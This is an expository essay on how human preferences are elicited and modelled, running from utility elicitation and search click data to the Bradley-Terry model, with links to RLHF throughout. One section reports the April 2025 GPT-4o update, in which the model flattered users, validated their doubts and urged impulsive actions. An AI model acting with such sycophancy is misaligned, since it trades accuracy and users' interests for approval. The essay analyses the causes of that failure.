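The customers in these tests were simulated and never made a mistake. Boutilier and colleagues say they left aside framing effects, inconsistent users and preferences that people construct during the interview, all problems found in the gambling experiments. They also concede that 160 questions may be too many for ordinary purchases, though acceptable for a high-stakes one. Real customers would have to answer dozens of questions about gambles, and the method would treat every answer as correct.

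*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) compared three rules for choosing questions by regret. The first judges a question by its less helpful answer, so it stops too soon when every question has a possible answer that would not reduce regret. The second gives the two answers equal weight, so it can keep choosing a question whose helpful answer is impossible. The third avoids this by weighting each answer by its estimated probability. It performed considerably better than the others, even though choosing by regret was meant to avoid probabilities.

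### ARNAULD and the user's own interface

Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, doubted that people could say which gambles they would accept over screen layouts. Their tool, ARNAULD, worked with SUPPLE, a program that designs interfaces automatically by minimising a cost function with more than forty weights. Before ARNAULD, developers set those weights by hand and had to revise them whenever someone added a new kind of control.

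ARNAULD learned the weights from comparisons. For example, the user might choose between a slider and a drop-down menu for dimming the lights. If the choice would force changes elsewhere, such as splitting the screen into tabs, the user also compared the two complete interfaces. ARNAULD collected further comparisons when users changed a control themselves. An algorithm then looked for weights that agreed with as many of the choices as possible, by as wide a margin as possible. This produced a cost function fitted to human comparisons, which a second program then optimised, much as in RLHF.

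Four people tried it: two SUPPLE developers and two other experienced programmers. All four produced usable weights in 10 to 15 minutes, while the developers had needed 20 to 40 minutes by hand. The developers' answers contradicted their own hand-set weights 26% and 22% of the time. Gajos and Weld take this as a sign that weights are hard to set by hand. That is plausible, but the change of format could also explain some of the conflict, as with the gamblers who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Four technically skilled users are too few to settle the question.

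The researchers compared ways of selecting questions in simulation. One method asked questions that would cut the range of plausible weights roughly in half, whichever way the user answered. The other asked questions that challenged the design choices in the interface that currently looked best. Both reached nearly ideal interfaces after about 25 questions, while random questions were much slower. When the simulated user gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, the second method still needed only about 25 questions, but the first did noticeably worse. The first method spread its questions evenly over the weights, so after a mistake it took too long to return to the weights affected.

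### Finding a favourite

An artist adjusting the look of a material only needs to find a setting they like. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a tool for finding one. The artist chooses between rendered examples, and the program uses those choices to fit a model of how much the artist would value other settings. It then picks the next example by expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best one so far. The program therefore shows few settings that the artist would almost certainly find ugly, even if its estimates of their value are imprecise.

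*A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) applied the idea to animated smoke and fluids, whose settings are hard for non-experts to understand. Users looked at a gallery of animations and said which they preferred. The program also reused what it had learned in earlier sessions, and it improved even though different users were looking for different animations. As with the database of earlier patients in the prenatal work, other people's answers reduced the number of questions a new user had to answer.

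Interactive evolution can work without a model of the user. The program displays a set of images or sounds, the user picks favourites, and the program combines and mutates them to make the next generation. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, covered uses from graphics to fitting hearing aids, and treated user fatigue as the main obstacle. A person can compare only a screenful of candidates at a time, and will usually put up with only ten or twenty generations. One remedy in the survey was a predictor that, like a reward model, estimated the user's ratings from earlier ones, so that the program could breed many candidates and show only the promising ones.

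Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues opened in 2007, instead divided the work among many people. Visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and could publish the results for anyone else to breed further. A line of pictures could therefore continue long after its first breeder lost interest. This suited a site with no fixed target, but it would not help measure what one particular person wants.

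In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite Picbreeder and the animation tool as related work that optimises for human preferences outside reinforcement learning. They also say that they would ideally choose comparisons by expected value of information, citing a 2012 paper by Akrour's group among others, but they leave this to future work. They do not cite Chajewska or Boutilier, and minimax regret has no recorded link to their method.

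### Choosing comparisons for RLHF

Answers are again scarce wherever one person has to teach a system. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that teaching a simulated robot to walk forward can take more than 700 pairwise comparisons. This is too many for a doctor or a game designer who wants a specific behaviour. A company training a chatbot can hire more annotators, as Picbreeder could draw on more visitors, so the company is limited more by its budget than by any one person's patience.

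The early elicitation programs recalculated after each answer, but on a large project a team of annotators cannot all wait while one of them finishes. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose comparisons in batches. They use experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements to take.

Each trajectory in their method has a list of numerical features, and comparing two trajectories gives information about the features on which they differ. Suppose a robot's runs differ in speed and smoothness. After many comparisons of fast runs with slow ones, another will reveal little, but comparing a smooth run with a jerky one could reveal a lot. The algorithm keeps a running total of the differences already covered and adds the pair that best covers what is missing. Because this total depends on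 the pairs chosen and not on people's answers, the algorithm can choose a whole batch before anyone responds.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that this version performs about as well as their basic algorithm with far fewer comparisons. Their guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The agent also has to produce a behaviour before anyone can judge it, so the most informative comparison may not be available. This does restrict the questions to things the agent can do, unlike the questions about cars that nobody could rent, but the method can still use up comparisons on telling apart two poor behaviours.

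Kompatscher and colleagues let the user choose which behaviours to compare. Their interface arranges all of the agent's recorded behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones on the same branch. The user picks two groups, watches the videos and says which group comes closer to the goal. An algorithm suggests groups to compare, but the user can ignore its suggestions. In simulations of six robotics tasks, the final policies earned 69.34% more reward than policies trained on standard pairwise comparisons. In a separate evaluation with experts, the interface yielded 86.7% more recorded preferences.

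The second figure needs careful interpretation because one judgement about two groups can produce many preferences between individual behaviours. These preferences are not independent evidence, and some will be wrong if a group contains both good and bad runs. The paper reports lower error rates, but the interface changes both the question format and the selection method, so the result does not show that better selection alone caused the gain.

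### When random questions are good enough

Active selection relies on a model of what the system is uncertain about, and that model is poor at the start. Kompatscher and colleagues cite earlier data-labelling experiments in which people who picked items from a visual overview sometimes did better than an algorithm that picked for them, especially during this "cold start". The advantage depended on how well the overview separated different kinds of item. The prenatal program avoided a cold start by using data from earlier patients, and the animation tool avoided one by using data saved from earlier sessions. A developer training a reward model for a new kind of task may have no such data, in which case random or hand-picked comparisons are a reasonable way to begin.

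Wrong answers are another risk, as one of ARNAULD's two methods showed. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed sometimes made results worse. This may be the same fault, but they did not establish why it happened.

There is good reason to expect trouble with language models, though. When a reward model gives two answers almost equal scores, it may lack data, and a comparison would be useful. But people may also have no settled preference between the two, and then an annotator's choice will be close to a coin toss. A selection method that cannot tell these cases apart will send annotators the questions they answer least consistently. Chajewska and colleagues, by contrast, found that their most valuable questions were mostly far from the point of indifference. They were looking for answers that would change a decision, whereas selecting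 close scores targets uncertainty of any kind.

Active selection has the clearest advantage when each answer takes a lot of time or money to collect, people answer fairly reliably, and a modest number of features describes the options well. ARNAULD's simulations met all three conditions. For a chatbot serving millions of people, the features are less clear and the annotators disagree more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still lists experimental design as a research topic for statisticians. If developers instead draw prompts at random from those that users send, the comparisons will cover requests in proportion to how common they are, whether or not any model is right. An active method may concentrate on odd cases just because the reward model's scores for them are uncertain.

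## Inferring preferences from what users do

People reveal preferences through ordinary use of a system. Someone who passes over three search results and opens the fourth has shown a preference without answering a question. This implicit feedback costs almost nothing to collect, and it comes from people who need the result. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims pointed out that users rarely agree to rate search results, while the major search engines were already receiving millions of queries a day. However, it is hard to tell which preference a click reveals.

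### From one click to three comparisons

Joachims argued against the simplest interpretation of clicks, that a clicked page is a relevant one. His evidence came from the records of an earlier search engine at Carnegie Mellon University that had used three ranking methods. People who judged the rankings found large differences in quality, yet the average position of the clicked links was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users apparently clicked on the most promising of the few links they looked at, even when the selection was poor.

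Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. Suppose a search returns five results and the user clicks only on the fourth. People tend to read from the top, so this user has probably seen the first three and decided against them. That gives three pairwise comparisons:

- result 4 is better than result 1
- result 4 is better than result 2
- result 4 is better than result 3

The click gives no information about result 5, which the user may never have seen. A single click on the first result would produce no comparisons, because the user skipped no other results.

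The comparisons then train a ranking function, which scores each result by multiplying its features by weights and adding the products. For example, result 4 might closely match the query's words (0.9) but be outside Google's top ten (0), while result 1 matches loosely (0.3) but is in the top ten (1). With weights of 0.5 and 0.4, result 1 ranks higher, with 0.55 to result 4's 0.45. Raising the first weight to 1 puts result 4 ahead, by 0.9 to 0.7. Joachims's algorithm, the ranking support vector machine, looks for weights that put as many pairs as possible in the right order by a clear margin. An exact search would take too long, so the algorithm adds a penalty for every pair that falls short of the margin and minimises the total.

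The rule for extracting comparisons always favours a lower result over a higher one, so a function that reversed every list would satisfy all the comparisons. Joachims added 50 artificial comparisons for each clicked page, each placing it above a randomly chosen candidate. These helped keep the new ranking fairly close to the original ones. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose, though it directly measures how far the new model has drifted from the original.

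About 20 researchers and students in Dortmund tried the method in a search engine that combined the results of five others. Joachims trained the ranking function on 260 of their queries and then compared it with Google. Users clicked on more of the new function's results in 29 queries and more of Google's in 13. The other 46 queries were tied or had no clicks. The function had an advantage, since Google's ranking was one of its features. It also served one small group with similar interests, and it had learned to favour pages from CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers.

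### What the eye tracker showed

The method assumes that people look at the results they skip. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tested this by recording students' eye movements. In the first phase, 34 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, with usable eye-tracking data from 29. In the second phase, with 22 participants and usable data from 16, some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. Nobody noticed the changes. Five judges also ranked the same results by how promising their summaries looked, and for the first phase they saw the results in random order.

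The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. To check whether Google's first result was simply better, the researchers compared the clicks with the judges' rankings. When the judges favoured the first result, students who clicked on just one of the two chose it 19 times out of 20. When the judges favoured the second, students still chose the first 5 times out of 7, and 10 times out of 17 when the researchers had swapped the top two results. The counts are small, but they suggest that people trust the engine's order over their own reading of the summaries, which Joachims and colleagues call trust bias.

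Clicks also depended on what else was on the page. Students clicked on worse results on the reversed pages. Among clicks in the top five positions, the clicked results had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' order, compared with 2.67 on the other pages. A click can therefore mean only that a result seemed better than the others on the page, even if it wasn't good.

Comparisons between results were more reliable. In the first phase, the preferences inferred from skipped results matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. In the second phase, accuracy was 88.0% on normal pages, 79.6% on swapped ones and 83.0% on reversed ones, and the differences were not significant. The method accounts for trust bias by recording a preference only when a user chooses a result over one the engine ranked higher,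 and for page quality by comparing only results on the same page.

Another rule, which treated a clicked result as preferred to an unclicked one just below it, initially scored even higher, at 84.1% accuracy, but it mostly confirms Google's existing order. Clicking the first link every time would have scored 62.4%. On reversed pages, where following the order no longer helped, the rule's accuracy was 70.0%.

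The eye tracker only partly confirmed that people look at the results they skip. Before clicking on the fourth result, students had looked at the third 80% of the time, the second 53% and the first 60%. The equipment missed some glances, but some of the three comparisons in the example above would probably still involve a result the user never read. The 80.8% already includes errors of this kind.

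Users also click before they have read the page, so a click is at best evidence that the result looked useful. The extracted preferences matched judges' preferences 78.2% of the time when the judges assessed the pages themselves and 83.1% of the time when they assessed summaries of the same results, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Interleaving and dueling bandits

Search logs contain reactions only to the rankings that an engine showed. Engineers can get cleaner comparisons by controlling what users see. Interleaving merges two rankings into one list that looks like any other results page. However far down the list users read, they have seen almost equally many top results from each ranking. If users click more often on results from ranking A, engineers judge A to be better. Users' trust in the top positions favours neither ranking, because both get a nearly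 equal share of those positions.

Joachims used this method in his test against Google, and it later spread to much larger systems. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports ten experiments in which a form of interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests, which show different versions to separate groups of users.

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, used such comparisons to improve a search engine while people were using it. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes its reward. In a dueling bandits problem, the learner tries two options and observes only which one wins. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* gives the taste of food as an example of something easy to compare that has no natural scale.

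Yue and Joachims's algorithm starts with the current weights of a ranking function and shifts them in a random direction to create a variant. It compares the two on the next query, for example by interleaving their results, and moves the weights a small step in that direction only if the variant wins. Any one result may be luck, but better variants win more often, so the ranking tends to improve. The algorithm has no separate reward model, since it uses the comparisons to update the ranking function directly.

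Search users, unlike paid annotators, get worse results when the system tries a bad option. Yue and Joachims therefore measured regret over the whole learning process. Each round compares the current ranking with a rival, and regret is based on how far the share of users who would prefer the best possible ranking to each of them exceeds 50%. If 60% would prefer the best ranking to the current one and 70% would prefer it to the rival, the round adds 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. They proved that expected total regret grows no faster than *T* to the power ¾, where *T* is the number of queries, so average regret per query approaches zero. The guarantee is weak in practice, because the number of queries has to grow 10,000-fold for the limit on average regret to fall tenfold.

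The proof also assumes that each ranking function has a hidden quality and that users choose between functions according to the Bradley-Terry model or a similar formula. Yue and Joachims tested the algorithm on real search data but simulated the users' choices.

### Engagement and endorsement

Interleaving can show which ranking attracts more clicks, but not whether people are glad afterwards that they clicked. This limitation matters most on social media and video sites, whose ranking systems predict what users will click, watch or share.

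In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a deliberate self, which weighs the value of continuing and decides whether to visit the platform at all.

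In the model, an item is worth *v* on average to the deliberate self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the user remains interested with probability *q*. Once that interest ends, the impulsive self may keep the session going, with probability *p* at each step. This gives:

- expected number of items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

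The table shows what happens when *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 6 |
| Harder to stop watching | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Hardest to stop watching | 9/10 | 4/5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

The platform can observe how many items the user views but not their value to the user, so the second and third feeds look equally successful, although one improved the user's experience and the other made it worse. If the platform keeps raising *p* because sessions are getting longer, it reaches a maximum of ten items at *p* = 5/6, where the user gains nothing overall. Any further increase makes the user quit. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it makes this mistake because it takes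 their behaviour as proof that they are.

When *p* = 0, longer sessions do mean happier users in this model, so behaviour is a reasonable guide if impulse plays little part. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow for content that is both more valuable and harder to put down, and more of it can benefit users up to a point.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected tweets that users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The engagement-based set contained more anger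 than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants did not prefer its political tweets to those in the other set.

A defender of behavioural data can reply that it records what people actually do. Someone can tell a survey that they want calmer political news without spending any time reading it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter's own randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking than with a chronological one. When the researchers instead ranked the collected tweets by what users said they valued, the selected tweets contained less anger and hostility but may have reinforced users' existing views.

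Kleinberg and colleagues do not refute this reply, because they assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. But their model suggests that return visits may reveal more about those preferences than session length does, because the deliberate self decides whether to come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) offers limited support for this. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting users' survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Others did not, and the result depended on the wording of the survey and the definition of retention. There was no clear public evidence on the point.

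### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots collect a signal that falls between an annotator's judgement and a click. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are deliberate, but users choose which answers to rate and usually rate each one on its own. In April 2025, OpenAI added this signal to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o, and the result was sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

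OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that this probably amplified the shift.

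Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user data and later called this "the wrong call".

As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the measures of user approval looked good while the product was getting worse in a way they did not capture. Relative judgements had helped with search clicks, where interleaving removes the advantage of a high position on the page, but they would not necessarily have revealed this decline. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses in A/B tests, and a user comparing two answers may also choose the more flattering one.

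OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a version of the model trained without that data. It had also been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

The psychology may also differ. A person who keeps scrolling against their better judgement has conflicting preferences, whereas someone who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice may not know that it is bad, and so would approve of it even on reflection. The closer precedent for that mistake is the search user who clicks on a promising summary before reading the page.

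OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help with users who come to regret a flattering conversation, but it would do less for those who never discover that the advice was wrong, since they have no reason to give a lower rating later or stop coming back.

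## Turning comparisons into a numerical score

Annotators and search logs both supply comparisons, but policy optimisation needs a numerical score for every answer, including those nobody has compared. Most reward models derive this score from the Bradley-Terry model, which its inventors used to rate chess players and compare samples of roast pork.

### Handwriting, chess and roast pork

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist in Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that a person who sees the same two specimens many times does not always choose the same one. He supposed that each specimen makes an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. If two specimens are close in quality, their impressions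 often come out in the wrong order. If they are far apart, one nearly always wins. The share of wins therefore measures the distance between them:

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x* √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*rσ*₁*σ*₂)

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the typical values, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the spreads of the two impressions, and *r* is the correlation between them. The number *x* is the share of wins converted into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all impressions vary equally and independently, and the distance is 1.41*x*.

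Thurstone then tested his law of comparative judgment on nationality preferences, a subject full of prejudice. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (Thurstone, 1928), 239 undergraduates chose which nationality they would rather associate with in each of the 210 possible pairs of 21 nationalities. Thurstone gave each nationality one score and used the scores to predict what percentage of students would prefer each nationality in a pair. The predictions were off by three percentage points on average. That is a good fit, because the percentages shifted by about two points when the same students answered 21 of the pairs again.

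At about the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo developed a way to rate chess players in tournaments where some had played more games than others. He gave each player a positive strength and set a player's chance of winning a game to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 30 should beat one of strength 10 in three games out of four, since 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75. He then chose the strengths that made the actual results most probable. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924, and its winner, Emanuel Lasker, wrote to him in appreciation. Statisticians mostly overlooked the paper, which some cite as 1928 and others as 1929. The earliest citation Glickman found in the literature on comparisons dates from 1955.

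By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same formula, in 1952, without citing Zermelo. They were comparing foods, and in their small example two tasters compared roasts from pigs raised on three diets. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) explains that people judge tastes and smells more easily a few at a time because their senses tire.

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice. It implies that, for any number of options, the chance of choosing one is its strength divided by the total strength of them all. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects around twenty derivations of the model, from psychology, physics and playground games.

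The formula is the same in each case, but the randomness comes from different sources. Thurstone attributed it to variation within one person from moment to moment, and Zermelo to the uncertain result of a game. The economist Daniel McFadden, who recalls in Access Magazine how he drew on Thurstone and Luce, attributed it to differences between people's tastes. So an 80% win rate may mean that everybody leans the same way, or that four people in five firmly prefer one option and the fifth firmly prefers the other.

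### The formula and the loss

Engineers usually work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the score *r* that a reward model produces. The formula then depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Thurstone's Case V uses a normal curve instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two curves usually give similar fits.

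To fit the scores, one calculates the likelihood, the probability of getting exactly the results observed. If A beat B in eight comparisons out of ten, the likelihood is *p*⁸(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the model's probability that A wins. This likelihood is highest at *p* = 0.8. With more pairs, one multiplies their likelihoods, assuming the judgements are independent.

Multiplying thousands of small numbers is awkward, so engineers take logarithms and change the sign. The result is a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small. For a single comparison it is:

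loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

In the example of the nervous speaker, the first scores (0.1 for the warm reply and 0.2 for the blunt one) gave the warm reply a 47.5% chance of winning, and a loss of 0.74 when it won. Fitting raised the chance to 80% and cut the loss to 0.22. As the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain, each result moves the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was. Here, the size of the adjustment starts at 0.525 (1 minus 0.475) and falls to 0.2 by the end.

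Zermelo gave each player a separate score, whereas a reward model computes an answer's score from its text. Adjusting the model to change one answer's score therefore also changes the scores of similar answers. The statistician Springall took a similar approach in 1973, replacing the separate scores with a weighted sum of each item's features, which made it possible to score an item before anyone had compared it with another.

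### A fit that goes wrong

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in 7 of 10. The gap between A and B is ln(8/2) = ln 4 = 1.39, and the gap between B and C is ln(7/3) = 0.85. Adding them gives a gap of 2.23 between A and C, so A should beat C about 90% of the time, compared with 91% under Case V.

So far the model fits perfectly, but only because it has two adjustable gaps and two results to match. The first real test is a direct comparison of A with C. If A wins only 5 of 10, no set of scores can match all three results, and the best compromise is 0.69 for A, 0.14 for B and 0 for C.

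| Comparison | Observed wins | Predicted wins after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 8 of 10 | 6.3 |
| B beats C | 7 of 10 | 5.3 |
| C beats A | 5 of 10 | 3.3 |

Every row is off by about 1.7 wins in the same direction. This happens because the best scores always reproduce each item's total number of wins (13 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C), so if A does better than predicted against B, it must do equally worse against C. The same constraint applies to B and C, so with three items any prediction errors must form a cycle.

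Bradley describes a test for whether such errors are too large to be due to chance. Here the test statistic is 3.6, just under the usual threshold of 3.84, so thirty judgements are not enough to reject the model. With the same percentages and twice as many judgements, the statistic would be 7.2 and the test would clearly reject the model.

Bradley writes that the model usually fitted his data on foods and consumer goods. In one taste test, with 372 comparisons of four versions of a product, the model's errors were well within what chance would produce. When the model did not fit, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges reacted to it. In the example, C might be the only answer with a joke.

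Reward-model data seldom allow this test. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so it is never compared with a third answer. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the replies of two language models. It had 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model, which is close to the kind of data Zermelo had in mind.

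When each answer appears in only one comparison, giving every answer its own score would not work. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that the model can assign an infinite score to a competitor that has won or lost every comparison, which is true of any answer compared only once. A reward model avoids this mainly by scoring answers based on features they share. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network trained this way can predict people's choices accurately, given enough data and a true score that varies smoothly with those features.

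Their proof assumes that a true score exists. Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone valued his law partly for its "formal checks of internal consistency", which require repeated comparisons among several items. If a reward model mispredicts a quarter of new comparisons, an engineer cannot tell from that figure whether the annotators were careless, the network was too weak or no single score would have fitted the comparisons.

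### What the score does not fix

Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Zermelo could likewise multiply his strengths by any number without changing the predictions, so he made them add up to 100. Liu and colleagues recommend either adopting a similar convention or treating a reward model's scores as only relative. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

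In RLHF the ambiguity goes further, since annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model gives 2.1 to a reply about stage fright and 1.4 to a proof in geometry, no annotator's judgement shows that the first is better. This does no harm when the policy only has to choose among answers to one prompt, but it matters if someone averages raw scores over different kinds of prompt to find a chatbot's weaknesses.

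The size of a gap is also easy to misread, because it measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. Nearly everyone will prefer a correctly spelled reply to the same reply with a spelling mistake, which produces a large gap. The gap between a safe drug dose and a dangerous one may be small, because annotators who know no pharmacology may split almost evenly. Unlike a pairwise comparison, the standard gamble could measure how much better one answer is than another.

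Even on Thurstone's own scale, the share of wins reliably measures distance only if all impressions vary equally. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example of three specimens, A, B and C, whose spreads are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4.5. B lies 2 units above A, and C lies 3 units above B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula would give both pairs the same gap, even though the second distance is 50% larger. A vague answer that annotators read in different ways would behave like C, which has the widest spread.

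Thurstone's remedy was to estimate a spread as well as a score for every specimen, which almost doubles the number of unknowns. With four specimens there are six unknowns and only six pairs, so no data are left over to test the fit. His full equation, which also includes a correlation, needs at least five specimens, and he called the arithmetic for a long series "almost prohibitive". Computers can now do the arithmetic, but the method still needs repeated comparisons of the same item, which is a serious obstacle when each answer appears only once.

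Some corrections are much simpler and add only one number to the model. Chess statisticians add one for the advantage of playing White, and the same term could account for a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first on the screen. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used one to allow for a fixed share of random answers.

### Circular choices and near-copies

A single score cannot represent circular preferences, which Amos Tversky produced in an experiment in 1969. He offered bets whose chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without figures, so neighbouring bets looked about equally likely to win. Some participants chose the larger prize each time they compared neighbouring bets, but chose the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series, where the difference in odds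 was obvious. This made their preferences circular. Tversky had selected participants who seemed inclined to do this in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that circular preferences can be systematic but not that they are common.

Something similar could happen with chatbot answers if annotators ignore small differences in accuracy and choose the friendlier reply. They could approve each small step from a correct but dry answer to a charming but wrong one, even though they would reject the last answer if they saw it beside the first.

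The Bradley-Terry model rules out circular preferences and also requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 7 to 3, then A must beat C at 28 to 3. Someone who was indifferent between A and C would break this rule without having a circular preference, as in the worked example.

Similar options cause a different failure. Luce's axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected with an example about recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, which later writers turned into one about transport. *Debreu's choice model* describes a traveller choosing between a car and a blue bus, who is then also offered a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour. If the traveller was equally likely to choose the car or the blue bus before, Luce's formula now gives each vehicle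 a probability of one third. A real traveller would still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses.

This exact problem does not arise when annotators compare only two answers, but it can when they rank several and engineers fit Luce's formula to the whole list. Similarity also distorts pairwise comparisons. Suppose people choose the warm reply over the blunt one 60% of the time, and choose a copy of the warm reply with a spelling mistake over the blunt one 58% of the time. The implied score gap between the two warm replies is 0.08, so the correct one should beat the misspelled one 52% of the time. In a direct comparison, it would win nearly always. A reward model trained on many near-copies could therefore learn to give trivial faults more weight than they have in other comparisons.

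Economists and psychologists responded with richer models. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, by Faruk Gul and co-authors, describes one in which a person first picks an attribute and then picks among the options that have it. The traveller chooses between "car" and "bus", and thinks about colour only after choosing "bus", so the car has the expected probability of one half and each bus has one quarter. When no two options share an attribute, the model reduces to Luce's. Using the model requires knowing or estimating which attributes people use, which is feasible for buses, but there is no agreed list of attributes for a chatbot's answers.

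### Judges with opposite tastes

Thurstone first stated his law for one person judging the same pair many times. He thought it would also work for a group, provided the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against part of what it was judging. In his study of students' attitudes to nationalities, the error was largest, at six points, for Jews. Fifteen per cent of the students were Jewish and many of the others were prejudiced, and Thurstone suspected that opinion of Jews might have two peaks.

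In Bradley and Terry's example, tasters compared pork roasts from pigs fed three different diets. Each taster compared every pair of diets five times, so each diet could win up to ten comparisons per taster.

| Diet | Wins, first taster | Wins, second taster | Wins, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The pooled results show no significant difference between the diets, but the two tasters differed significantly from each other. The first disliked the diet that the second liked best. Based on the pooled scores, diet 1 should beat diet 2 in 37% of comparisons. Scores fitted separately give 10% for the first taster and 64% for the second. The pooled scores are still of some use, because they rank diet 2 highest, and it was joint favourite for one taster and second for the other.

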